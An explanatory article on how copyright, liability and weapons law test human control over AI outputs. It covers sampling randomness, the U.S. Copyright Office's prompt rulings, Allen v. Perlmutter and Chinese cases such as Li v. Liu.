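# Human control over AI outputs in copyright, liability and weapons law

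## What the law asks about human control

Human control over AI outputs is the degree to which a person determined, supervised or could have stopped what an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced or did. An output may be an image, a diagnosis, a bank transfer or the selection of a weapon's target. A test of control is a legal rule that depends on human control. Copyright law makes ownership of an output depend on it. Liability law uses it to help decide who pays when an output does harm, and weapons law uses it to decide whether an armed force may use a system.

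Courts and treaty-makers developed most of these tests for people and simpler machines, such as cameras, lorries and mines. The tests are harder to apply to AI systems because of how those systems work.

### From prompt to output

Older AI systems followed rules that programmers wrote, and the same input gave the same output. Modern systems learn from examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers, the companies that build these systems, feed large amounts of text, images or other data through a neural network. The network consists of layers of connected processing nodes. When it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, known as weights. Nobody writes the resulting rules, and nobody can easily work them out from the weights. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025),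 a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, notes that even a model's developers struggle to know why it produced a particular output, and lists this opacity among the features of AI that cause legal problems.

A user steers the finished system mainly through a prompt, usually a written description of what the user wants. From the prompt, a language model calculates a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random using those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The *temperature* setting changes the probabilities, since each token's probability is proportional to e^(score/temperature). Suppose there are only two possible tokens and one scores a point higher than the other. The software picks the higher-scoring token about 73 times in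 100 at temperature 1, 88 times at 0.5 and 62 times at 2. At temperature zero, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes, it should in theory always pick the most likely token.

Image generators have their own source of randomness. Midjourney, for example, starts from a field of visual noise, like television static, and turns it into a picture that fits the prompt. A number called the seed determines the noise, and the system normally picks the seed at random.

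The system also fills in whatever the prompt leaves open. For the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), officials asked Google's Gemini for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with a long list of instructions about lighting and detail. The image included the cat and the pipe but lacked the highly detailed wood they had requested, and Gemini added a human hand holding the newspaper. When they ran the prompt again, the cat looked much different. Some products also rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it.

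Randomness in sampling is a design choice that an operator can switch off. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) separates it from the randomness that comes from the machinery running the model, which is surprisingly large. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines gave one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, which switches off sampling randomness. They got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

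The answers differed because a server handles many users' requests together, and the size of the group changes the order in which the chips add up rounded numbers. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two tokens with almost the same score is chosen. After the researchers rewrote the arithmetic so that group size no longer mattered, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42.

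So whoever runs the system could pay to remove part of the unpredictability, which may matter when a court asks who should have prevented a harm. It matters less to a user's claim to have made the output, because the user can reuse the same seed and get nearly the same picture again without deciding anything more about what is in it.

### Agents

An AI agent is a system that receives a goal and works out the steps itself. The Law Commission gives the example of a person who tells an agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent breaks the task into parts (choosing a place, finding a hotel, staying within the budget) and carries them out, buying the flights through a web browser.

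Mukherjee and Chang (2025) point out in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* that an image generator's output may surprise the user, but its action does not, because it will always make an image. An agent's actions vary too. They imagine two researchers who ask the same agent about the effectiveness of climate policy. One receives a report built on econometrics and the other a report on political feasibility, because a chance choice of sources early on shaped everything after it.

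A user who dislikes a picture can delete it, but the holiday agent may have paid for the flight before anyone checks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more generally that agents act with limited oversight, so people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

Some lawyers now include the user's limited control in the definition of AI. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, defined AI in a consultation draft as "a technology that is autonomous". According to *UKJT consultation*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the phrase covers an unpredictable link between input and output, opaque reasoning and the user's limited ability to control the output. On that definition, no user fully controls an AI system, so no user could pass a legal test that required full control. Any workable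 test has to be about the degree of control, or about control over something other than the output.

### The legal concepts

Copyright gives the author of an original work exclusive rights over it. It protects expression, meaning the particular form of the work, but not the idea, so anyone may write a novel about a shipwreck as long as they do not copy someone else's. In *Feist* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that a work needs only slight creativity to qualify, but that hard work alone is not enough. US law also requires a human author, so a monkey's photographs of itself got no protection. For AI outputs, the U.S. Copyright Office looks for sufficient human control over the expressive elements.

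A person is liable in negligence if they owed the claimant a duty of care, breached it by failing to take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm. Strict liability needs no proof of fault. If a defective kettle electrocutes its owner, the manufacturer may have to pay however careful it was. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong because of the relationship between them, as when a delivery firm compensates a cyclist its driver knocked down. This doctrine fits AI badly because an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot commit a wrong for which someone else could be liable.

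The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's final statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (2026), deals with unintended harm. The Taskforce thinks the common law can cope with most of it, but the Law Gazette reported that it also warned that "liability gaps" may open where a claimant has to prove causation through the decisions of an autonomous system.

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Under the rule of distinction, attackers must distinguish fighters and military objects from civilians, and must spare the wounded and those who surrender. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Attackers must also take practical precautions, such as checking the target, choosing means that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack that turns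 out to be unlawful.

How much of this requires a human is disputed. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to arms negotiators from Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that telling civilians from combatants often depends on cues such as tone of voice and body language, and proportionality on the judgement of a reasonable commander. Both organisations want a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who also works with engineers, takes no side on the ban, but his *Controlling Humans and Machines* (2016) allows that automated systems may at some point be better than soldiers at telling civilians from combatants. If they are, the memorandum's argument that complying with the law requires human control weakens, and its case has to rest on its separate argument that people should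 make life-and-death decisions whatever the error rate.

### Three roles for control

Control can be a condition for receiving a right. In *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), a printing company argued before the US Supreme Court that a photograph was the work of a machine and so had no author. The Court disagreed because the photographer had posed his subject, arranged the costume and draperies, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

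Control can also be a reason to hold someone liable for a loss. A delivery firm pays for an accident its driver causes partly because it directs how the driver works. A customer who hires an independent haulier for the day usually does not pay for the haulier's bad driving.

The law can also make control a condition for permission to act. A Hague convention of 1907 prohibited laying unanchored contact mines at sea unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stopped controlling them. A navy that lays a mine that stays dangerous for longer breaks this rule even if no ship comes near it.

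These roles give the same person reason to claim control in one case and deny it in another. If a company uses an image generator for an advertisement and a rival copies the picture, the company will want to show that its staff determined every detail. If the picture turns out to copy someone else's, the company will prefer to say that its staff did not know what the system would produce. Weapons law also differs in timing, because a commander needs the answer before the attack, while a judge in a copyright or accident case can work out afterwards who controlled what.

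### Five questions about any test of control

Smith observes that the word "control" may make an engineer think of a loop of sensors and motors, a lawyer think of a grant of authority from a principal to an agent, and the public think of runaway cars. The engineers who defined the standard levels of driving automation avoided the word. Lawyers cannot, because it already appears in treaties and judgments, but they can specify what it means in each use by asking five questions.

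1. What must a person control? When Nicaragua sued the United States over rebels whom the US had financed, trained and equipped, the International Court of Justice required control over the particular operations in which the violations occurred, and found too little of it.
2. Who must have the control? If a firm gives another company's model extra training and a bank then uses it to screen loans, the candidates include the developer, the firm that adapted the model, the bank as deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) and the bank's own clerk.
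3. When must they have it? A soldier who lays a tripwire mine makes the last decision on laying it, whereas a soldier with a remote control decides at the moment of detonation, and the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, as Human Rights Watch and IHRC stress, prohibits only the tripwire kind.
4. Does the power to control suffice, or must someone use it? Under an amendment to one of the two international road traffic conventions, Smith reports, drivers count as "able to control" their vehicles so long as they can override or switch off the systems that influence the driving.
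5. What effect does unpredictability have? A photographer can own a picture from a fixed camera although nobody knew which animal would walk past, while the UN General Assembly condemned chemical and biological weapons in 1969 partly because their effects are often unpredictable.

The fourth question is also ambiguous, since controlling something can mean commanding it or only checking it. A person who must approve every strike acts as a check, and so does software that blocks any strike on a hospital. Smith points out that both could have a veto over the same attack, and worries that enthusiasm for human control will make the software's veto harder to defend. Most cars, for example, have no speed limiter, though limiters would save lives, because people value the driver's discretion. This is a fair objection to treating control as good in itself, because a test of control establishes who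 decided or could have decided, and a person in full control can still decide badly.

### Two issues

Legal tests of human control can give different answers on the same facts without conflicting. A user might have too little control over an image to own the copyright but enough to be responsible for publishing it, because ownership depends on how the image was created and responsibility on the act of publishing. The tests would conflict if one rule required what another penalised, or if two rules needed opposite findings about the same fact.

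The other question is whether a single notion of control could ground responsibility for what AI systems do. Human Rights Watch and IHRC think it can, at least for weapons, if the law requires control in advance. A commander who cannot prevent or punish a machine's actions would escape liability in most cases, but they argue that requiring control means someone can always be held to account.

Mukherjee and Chang doubt that the law can keep separating human contributions from machine ones. A user's past requests shape what an agent does, its answers shape the next request, and after enough rounds nobody can trace an idea to its source. They conclude that the law may have to treat the two kinds of contribution as equivalent because there is no practical alternative. The problem is most serious in copyright, where officials sort the elements of a work by who made them, though even there Mukherjee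 and Chang accept that clear logs can sometimes settle the matter. They extend the worry to liability, where it looks weaker. The victim of a ruinous hotel booking needs to know who should have set a spending limit, not whose idea the hotel was, and the claim could succeed even if nobody controlled the booking.

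## Authorship in the United States: control over expression

An AI output has no copyright in the United States unless a person authored some of the expression in it, and the U.S. Copyright Office usually decides first whether anyone did. Copyright arises when someone creates a work, but owners generally have to apply to the Office before they can sue, and a registration certificate creates a presumption that the copyright is valid. The Office examines about half a million applications a year. According to its *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief filed in a Colorado lawsuit, it has registered thousands of works created using AI. Most disputes are therefore about which parts of a work the AI user owns.

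### From the camera to the Creativity Machine

The Office traces its test to *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony*, an 1884 Supreme Court case about a photograph. The Court defined an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin", and the photographer qualified because of the choices he had made in staging the picture. The Court distinguished his portrait from a "mere mechanical reproduction", so its ruling did not protect photographs as such. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, concluded from this in *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008) that a photograph can have copyright to the extent that it reflects the photographer's decisions about such things as pose, background and lighting.

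Both sides in the AI cases rely on *Sarony*, because the Court mentioned the photographer's "original intellectual conceptions" and the "visible form" he gave them. Someone who writes a long prompt has conceived something, but the dispute is over whether they have also given it visible form.

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, brought a case in which no person had done either. In 2019 he applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler's *Cert Denied, But One Thing Is Cert-ain*, he described it as "Created autonomously by machine", named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its sole author, and claimed only ownership of the copyright for himself. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal court in Washington upheld the refusal in 2023.

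The appeals court for the District of Columbia agreed in 2025, mainly because of the wording of the Copyright Act. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to the author's widow, widower or children, and an application includes the author's nationality or domicile. These provisions make sense only if authors are human. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*).

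*Thaler v. Perlmutter* did not decide how much a person must contribute to count as an author, because Thaler said that he had played no part in making the picture. The question he put to the Supreme Court, which the Artificial Inventor Project's *Thaler v Perlmutter* reproduces, was broader and covered any output without "a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". But the Court refused to hear the case, which was not a ruling on that question, and the appeals court's decision does not bind federal courts in other parts of the country.

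### What a prompt contributes

In its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that stands in for human creativity. A studio that uses AI to make an actor look younger keeps its copyright, and so does a songwriter who asks a chatbot for ideas and then writes the song. The same software can fall into either category, depending on how people use it. When the system makes the expressive choices, the Office looks at what the person contributed, which is usually prompts.

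The Office treats a prompt as a set of instructions that conveys ideas, which copyright does not protect. Its reasoning draws on cases about people who commissioned works from others. In *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a company's representative told programmers what tasks the software should perform and how it should sort data, and the court held that she was not an author. In *Andrien* (1991), a man gave a printer a collection of maps with specific directions for combining them, and the court accepted him as a possible author because the printer only had to carry out the directions. A person who delegates the making of a work can be its author only if the remaining work is "rote or mechanical transcription". The Office accepts that AI systems might one day work like Andrien's printer, but it concluded in January 2025 that they did not yet.

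Its picture of the cat in a robe illustrates why. The prompt did not mention the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose or facial expression, or what it wore under the robe, so all of these came from Gemini. The second run produced a very different cat that also fit the prompt, so the person who wrote the prompt did not decide the features on which the two pictures differ.

In the Office's view, repeated prompting does not strengthen a claim to authorship, because the user is only "re-rolling" the dice. Hours of work do not count under *Feist*, and a revised prompt works the same way as the first one. A Beijing court has been more generous toward repeated prompting. A Christian publishers' association had told the Office that someone who prompts until the picture is right is no different from a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas. The comparison fails for a system that starts each picture from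 scratch, because a painter's earlier dabs stay on the canvas. It works much better for a tool that keeps the picture and changes one part of it.

Some users rely instead on "authorship by adoption", the theory that a person becomes the author of an unplanned result by accepting it. The theory goes back to *Alfred Bell v. Catalda* (1951), a case about engravings of old paintings. The court remarked that an engraver's bad eyesight, or a clap of thunder that made him jump, might produce a variation that he could adopt as his own. Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, law professors whom the Office quotes, reply that if acceptance alone were enough, the wrong person would count as the author and would in effect gain rights in ideas. Daniel Gervais, also a law professor, argues that someone who goes to a gallery looking for a painting of an elephant at sunset does not become its author by finding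 one. The Office agreed with them. The engraver in the court's example made the variation himself, whereas the AI user adopts something that the system made.

The Office also says that authorship depends on the degree of human control, not on whether the person could predict the result. This is a change of emphasis from its 2023 ruling on the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn*, which relied on the artist's inability to predict what Midjourney would create. The artist's lawyer objected in IPWatchdog's *Recognizing AI-Assisted Art* (2023) that the legal standard was a "modicum of creativity" and that the Office should have looked at the human input instead of the tool's output.

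The Office still cites the variation between outputs, but now as evidence of how much the user left undecided, which is the better use of it. Predictability cannot be enough for authorship, because a user could then become an author just by fixing the seed. Wildlife photography suggests that predictability is not necessary either.

### Three ways to be an author

The Office recognises three kinds of contribution that can give a person copyright in part of an AI output.

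A person can give an AI system their own work as input. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with roses and gave it to an image generator with a prompt for a photorealistic cyborg woman. The outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, and the arrangement of the stems and leaves were visible in the output, *Rose Enigma*. The Office registered the drawing as far as it was perceptible in the output, but not the realistic skin, lighting and shadows. Another applicant made *Suryast* by giving an AI painting app his photograph and an instruction to apply the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office's Review Board refused registration because the output did not clearly show the photograph and he had too little control over how the app changed it.

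A person can also modify what the system produced. Midjourney lets users mark a region of an image and regenerate only that region, for example to turn a trail through a meadow into a stream. The Office thinks that tools like this, unlike prompts alone, can let a user control the selection and placement of individual elements. Whether the changes are creative enough for copyright depends on the case, and any copyright covers only what the person added.

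Finally, a person can select and arrange AI-generated material. Kashtanova wrote the text of *Zarya of the Dawn* and obtained its images from Midjourney with, in the artist's words, "hundreds or thousands of descriptive prompts". The Office registered the comic without knowing that the images came from Midjourney. In February 2023 it replaced the registration with a narrower one, which covers the text and Kashtanova's selection and arrangement of the images and words. The individual Midjourney images are not protected. A stranger could probably put one of them on a T-shirt without infringing US copyright, but could not reprint the comic.

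*A Single Piece of American Cheese* is a single image of a stained-glass face with a third eye. Kent Keirsey, the head of the AI company Invoke, generated an image and then edited it by inpainting, each time marking an area, having the system fill it in several ways and choosing one. He made about 35 such edits, according to PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025). Invoke claimed rights in the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted parts, but not in the parts themselves. The Copyright Office refused the application in August 2024, then reconsidered and registered the work on 30 January 2025, the day after it published its report.

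William Patry, a copyright lawyer, pointed out in *Cheese and AI* (2025), on the Patry Copyright Blog, that the two versions look much alike and that the changes took only ten minutes. But the time spent cannot count against Keirsey if it does not count in favour of someone else who spent hundreds of hours. It is harder to explain why choosing among fills 35 times is authorship when the Office says that choosing one finished image is not.

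It seems to matter that each of Keirsey's choices stayed in the picture while he made the next. If the system offered him four options every time, the 35 rounds could have ended in 4^35 different pictures, more than a billion trillion, and he arrived at one of them through his choices. Someone who runs 624 prompts and gets four images from each is choosing among about 2,500 finished pictures. The number of possible pictures is not a legal test, since choosing from a very large gallery would not make a customer an artist, but it does show how quickly small decisions add up when a tool preserves them.

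### Allen v. Perlmutter

Jason Allen used 624 Midjourney prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which won an art award at a state fair in 2022. His application to the Copyright Office in September 2022 named him as the sole author and did not mention AI. The examiner knew of Midjourney's role because the picture had become national news, and asked for the prompts. Allen declined to disclose them, saying that this might be like explaining a magic trick. He described them only in general terms, as covering the subject, type of scene, genre, tone, use of colour, composition, and style or era.

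Midjourney returned four images for each prompt. Allen eventually chose one, asked for variations on it and picked one of those. He then enlarged it, corrected details in Photoshop and enlarged it again with another program. The examiner agreed that he had added new authorship, and offered to consider registering his contribution if he disclaimed the part Midjourney had generated. Allen declined. The Copyright Office turned down two requests for reconsideration, and in September 2024 Allen sued the Office and Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, in the federal court in Colorado. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that his present lawyer also represents Thaler. Thaler said that no human had made his picture, whereas Allen says he made his own.

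Allen filed his main arguments in August 2025. He compares Midjourney to a camera and says that *Sarony* never required an author to make the work physically. He cites a law review article for the claim that Sarony himself relied on assistants to stage the scene and operate the camera. He adds that artists have always owned the results of lucky accidents, citing *Alfred Bell*, and that a picture that won a state competition must be more creative than a telephone directory, the kind of work at issue in *Feist*. He also argues that the Office turned a Register of Copyrights' 1965 remarks into a requirement that the Copyright Act does not contain.

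The government agrees that authors may use machines and need not make a work with their own hands, but it denies that Allen decided what was in the picture. He does not claim to have specified the number of people, their dresses, the background or the position of the light sources. The government points out that, according to Midjourney's own documentation, the system "works best with simple, short sentences", randomises whatever the user leaves out, and will probably include a cake if asked for a party without one. One prompt in the file, "celadon owl pitcher", produced twelve pictures of green owl-shaped jugs with different shapes, colours and eyes.

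The government says that randomness does not bar registration and only indicates how much of the expression came from Midjourney. It responds to the point about the state competition by saying that the Office never found the picture uncreative. *Feist* requires some creativity and requires that it be the applicant's own, and Allen failed the second requirement. The Office also denies that it invented a rule in 1965, saying that the Register was restating what courts had long required of authors.

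The government's weakest claim is that Allen could only accept or reject a whole image at each stage. The variations feature gave him new images similar in style and composition to the one he had picked, so his choice at one stage affected the images at the next. But Midjourney had produced the composition that carried over. The greatest weakness in Allen's position is that he is asking a court to find that his prompts determined the picture while keeping those prompts secret.

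His best argument compares prompting to the way Sarony directed his assistants. The government answers that the Supreme Court did not consider the assistants. That is true, but it does not explain why a photographer who directs assistants can be an author when a prompter who directs software cannot. A fuller answer would have to be that Sarony could see the sitter, the drapery and the light before the exposure, and could have any one of them changed without changing the others.

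Edward Lee, a law professor, filed a friend-of-the-court brief supporting Allen in September 2025, according to the Artificial Inventor Project's *Allen v Perlmutter*. Lee has argued for some time that AI users can qualify as authors through selection, coordination and arrangement. He presented the registration of *American Cheese* as confirmation in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on “selection, coordination, and arrangement”* (2025). Protection on that basis would be narrower than Allen wants, because it would not cover the AI-generated elements.

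In January 2026 the government asked the judge, William J. Martínez, to dismiss the case. As of June 2026, Law360 listed no ruling. A ruling may resolve little about prompts in general. The judge has to interpret the statute independently, but he must accept the Office's factual findings if substantial evidence supports them. He could therefore uphold the finding that Midjourney gave users little control in 2022 without deciding about other systems. The government says that even if Allen wins, the court can only send the application back to the Office for reconsideration.

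### Wild animals, paint and film sets

Three kinds of artists give up some control over their work and are still its authors, so they are a good test of the Copyright Office's rule.

The Office says that when a wildlife photographer uses a fixed camera, the copyright rests mainly on the photographer's choice of angle, location, speed and exposure. Every picture from that camera will share the same frame and viewpoint whatever walks into it, while the twelve owl jugs share only the idea of a green owl-shaped jug. This seems to be the difference between the two kinds of chance, and the Office's rule accounts for it well.

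The Copyright Office has more trouble explaining why it registers ordinary photographs so readily. Its manual describes ten members of a camera club who photograph the Washington Monument on the same afternoon. Some of the pictures are remarkably similar, but the Office will register all ten. *Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the authors' group Authors Alliance, illustrates the example with an AI-generated image of the photographers, labelled as uncopyrightable. It is hard to believe that each club member made more creative decisions than Allen did.

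The Office can reply that the club members own very little. In *Harney v. Sony* (2013), an appeals court held that a photographer's copyright did not cover the pose of the father and daughter in his picture, their clothes or the church behind them. Allen must still disclaim Midjourney's contribution, though, while the club members need not disclaim the monument. The government's explanation is that anyone can see that a photographer did not build the monument, but nobody can tell by looking which parts of Allen's picture came from a machine.

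Jackson Pollock could not control exactly where his dripped paint landed, but he chose the colours, the number of layers, the depth of the texture and the placement of each addition, and he applied the paint with his own movements. If he had instead told an AI system to make "a dense abstract drip painting in black and white" and taken the fifth result, he would have chosen only a style, and under the US Copyright Office's rule he would own no copyright in the picture.

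Film directing is the most awkward comparison for the Copyright Office, because much of it consists of telling other people what to do, asking for another take and picking the best one. The Office says human collaborators differ from AI because whoever hires an artist can oversee, direct and understand the artist's contributions. Lawyers at Perkins Coie object in *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Works* that the Office does not clearly explain why an AI user with enough influence over the result cannot also oversee and direct.

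Directors can usually correct one thing at a time, for example by asking the actor to pause before the last line while the set and lighting stay the same. Actors, camera operators and designers can also sign over their rights or work as employees, in which case the law treats the employer as the author. Directing a film therefore does not prove that instructions alone make someone an author, because a film also includes other people's authorship, which contracts can transfer, while an AI system has no authorship to sign over.

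### Should a detailed prompt be enough?

The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Office that a person who instructs a system in enough detail should be the author if the output reflects that person's original conception of the work. Other commenters made the point more simply, saying that a user who asks for a city under water gets one. Samantha Hedrick had earlier defended AI users, writing to the US patent office that the key issue was who turns the concept into expression, and that no foreseeable use of an algorithm should undermine a human's claim to authorship.

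The underwater city example does not help much, because an underwater city is an idea that different painters would paint differently. Samuelson and her colleagues have a better case. Their test is whether the details in the output came from the person. The Copyright Office applies a similar test, and they disagree with the Office mainly about whether prompts can ever supply enough detail. The Kernochan Center, a copyright institute, also objected that one prompt can lead to a practically unlimited number of images, so a copyright covering all of them would come close to protecting a method of making images, which the Copyright Act forbids. That objection is no longer persuasive if the copyright covers only the one image the user ended up with, and only the details that the prompt fixed.

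In *Stay Original*, Sng (2025) proposes that the Copyright Office avoid the argument about authorship by judging AI-generated works by their originality, and recommends a different approach to disclosure. But under *Feist*, a work is original only if its author created it independently and with some creativity, so an examiner would still need to know whose creativity it was.

### The tools of 2026

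The Office said that its view of prompts depended on the technology generally available in January 2025. Within a few months, companies had released models that let users edit an image step by step in plain English. The government says in the *Allen* brief that the case does not concern these models. It dismissed Allen's first 623 prompts because nothing in the file suggested they had influenced the 624th. That reason does not apply to a tool that keeps the image from one instruction to the next.

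With such a tool, a user could edit the Office's cat image by asking for the stray human hand to be removed, then for a ginger cat, a tartan robe and a rainy window on the left. Each request is a prompt and leaves some details to the system, such as the exact folds of the robe. But if the tool changes nothing else in the picture, the user is doing in words roughly what Keirsey did by marking areas and choosing fills. It would be odd to treat Keirsey as an author, but not this user, only because Keirsey used a mouse.

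The Copyright Office's general test can stand, but its statement that prompts alone do not provide enough control is now too broad. The statement still holds for a single prompt, however long, and for repeated attempts that each start from scratch. For a series of edits, the Office would do better to apply its rules on modification and arrangement and ask which features of the final picture the user determined. The resulting copyright would often be narrow, and might cover the placement of the cat, robe and window but not the fur.

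Newer tools do not always give users more control. The Office also warned that automatic improvement of prompts could reduce the user's role. If a system receives the instruction "make it better", plans its own twenty edits and returns four finished pictures, it has done the work that Keirsey did himself, and the user only chooses among the results.

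## Authorship in China, the European Union and the United Kingdom

Nine months after the U.S. Copyright Office refused to protect the Midjourney images in *Zarya of the Dawn*, a Beijing court ruled that a person who had typed prompts into a similar system owned the copyright in the resulting picture. Courts in the European Union have mostly ruled closer to the American position. Under a United Kingdom statute, a work can have an author even when nobody made a creative choice.

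### Li v. Liu

The Beijing Internet Court decided *Li v. Liu* in November 2023. That February, Li had used Stable Diffusion, an image model that anyone can download, to make a photorealistic image of a young woman at dusk. Li posted it on the social network Xiaohongshu, tagged as an AI illustration. Four days later Liu, a blogger, used the image without the network's watermark to illustrate a poem about love in March. Li sued for an apology and 5,000 yuan.

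Li could show the court how the picture was made. Li had downloaded a version of the model specialised in Asian faces and an add-on called "hanfugirl", then written a list of things the picture should contain, including a Japanese idol, reddish-brown plaits, film grain and "golden hour" light, and a list of things to avoid, such as cartoons and bad hands. Li set the seed to 2692150200 and generated a picture. Li then reduced the weight of the add-on, lowered the seed by one, and added nine terms such as "shy" and "cool pose", generating a new picture after each change. Li posted the fourth picture.

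Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Beijing Internet Court grants copyright to AI-generated image for the first time* (2024) puts the number of prompts at over 150. This matches the number of separate terms in the two lists, so it probably isn't a count of repeated attempts. Li had copied all but eight of the roughly 130 terms in the second list from a post in an online forum, so the court protected a smaller contribution than the number suggests.

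Chinese law protects original intellectual achievements in literature, art and science that can take a certain form. The judges accepted that the model had "drawn" nearly all the lines and colours. But Li had designed the woman and her presentation through the prompts, arranged the layout through the settings, and kept adjusting until satisfied with the result, which in the judges' view showed Li's aesthetic choice and personal judgement. They added that protection must be decided case by case, and that a user's claim gets stronger as the instructions become more specific and less like other people's.

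Li also generated different pictures in court by changing single terms or settings. The judges concluded that the picture was not a "mechanical" achievement that would come out the same whoever made it. The demonstration is weak evidence of authorship, because changing the seed by one also produces a different picture, and nobody has an aesthetic reason to prefer seed 2692150199 to 2692150200. Li's decisions about what to change after seeing the results are better evidence.

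Like the U.S. Copyright Office, the judges compared prompting to commissioning a painting, where the painter is normally the author, but they drew the opposite conclusion. They reasoned that a model, unlike a painter, has no will of its own, so the user is simply a person with a tool. They also ruled out the model's designer, who had made the tool without intending this picture and whose licence claimed no rights in outputs. But ruling out the model and its designer does not prove that Li was the author, since a picture can have no author. To justify treating Li as the author, the judges added a policy argument that copyright exists to encourage creation and should encourage people to create with the newest tools.

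Liu had to apologise publicly and pay 500 yuan, about $70, according to The Decoder's *Beijing Internet Court grants copyright to AI-generated image*. The judges also told Li to disclose the use of AI prominently.

### Proof of the creative process

The decision did not bind other Chinese courts, but some followed it. According to Global Law Experts, a court in Changshu announced in March 2025 that it would protect an AI image whose maker had written prompts, selected among the outputs and then edited the result. SCL, a society for technology lawyers, reports that Chinese courts had already protected AI-assisted texts in 2019 and 2020.

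In the same month as the Changshu announcement, a court in nearby Zhangjiagang refused to protect three pictures of butterfly-shaped chairs. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (2025), the court required the user to document the process and show unique choices and modifications, such as refined prompts and adjusted settings, that changed what the system first produced. The claimant could not do so. PYMNTS reported that the claimant also could not reproduce the original pictures from identical prompts, and that the judges counted this unpredictability against protection.

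The Beijing Internet Court then became stricter about evidence. A content creator named Zhou sued a former business partner for using a picture Zhou had made of a crystal cat pendant. Zhou had kept no record of how the picture was generated and offered a re-creation instead. But Zhou had made the re-creation with the software's function for describing an existing picture in words, so it showed what the picture looked like but not what Zhou had originally typed. The court rejected the claim and a higher court upheld the ruling, according to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection*. Judge Wang Yanjie said that generating a picture takes significantly less intellectual effort than painting one, and advised creators to keep their prompts, sketches and records of what they selected and changed.

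Li's evidence was also a re-creation, and it succeeded because Li had the original prompts, settings and seed and could generate the same picture again. Since then, a claimant's inability to reproduce the output has counted against authorship, according to *Intellectual Property 2026* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Reproduction is a reasonable test of whether the claimant generated the picture, but a much weaker test of creativity, because someone who made fifty careful changes on a website that hides the seed would fail it.

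In November 2025, a Shanghai court rejected an art company's claim to copyright in six Midjourney prompts as literary works. The company had used the prompts, which combined Art Nouveau, a particular painter's style, deep-sea creatures and mirror symmetry, to generate images. The defendants entered the same prompts and published very similar images. 정 (2026) explains the ruling in *공들인 프롬프트, 회사 권리가 될 수 있는가*, a Korean lawyer's column. The prompts listed conventional elements without any structure and described only ideas for an image. A prompt with a narrative or unusual wording might qualify for copyright.

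Li's prompts were also lists of conventional elements. If such a list contains only ideas, the expression in the picture must have come from elsewhere, most likely the model. The two rulings are compatible only if Li's authorship rested on the settings, the adjustments and the final selection. The Beijing judges relied on those, but also on the prompts.

In December 2025 a court in Xinjiang held that images made with a single click are not works, as MLex's *China Xinjiang court rejects copyright protection for one-click AI images* (2025) reported. Such cases are the easiest to decide, and the court in *Li v. Liu* would probably have ruled the same way if Li had stopped at one click.

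### China's Supreme Court declines to choose

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes but did not address this question. Li Jian, who heads its intellectual property division, told reporters that opinions on it had differed too widely (孟, 2026, *最高法发布重要《意见》*). For now the court intends to guide lower courts through reference cases and answers to judges' questions, according to the court newspaper's article *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026).

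Chinese scholars are also divided, partly over the Beijing court's policy argument. In *论人工智能时代著作权法的功能实现* (2026), Wan Yong and Li Yalan of Renmin University argue that copyright law should not give the AI industry an extra incentive, and that doing so would discourage people who create by traditional means. They think a machine's involvement weakens the causal link between a person's actions and the result, and that a long, elaborate prompt does not necessarily restore it. The U.S. Copyright Office's reasoning is similar.

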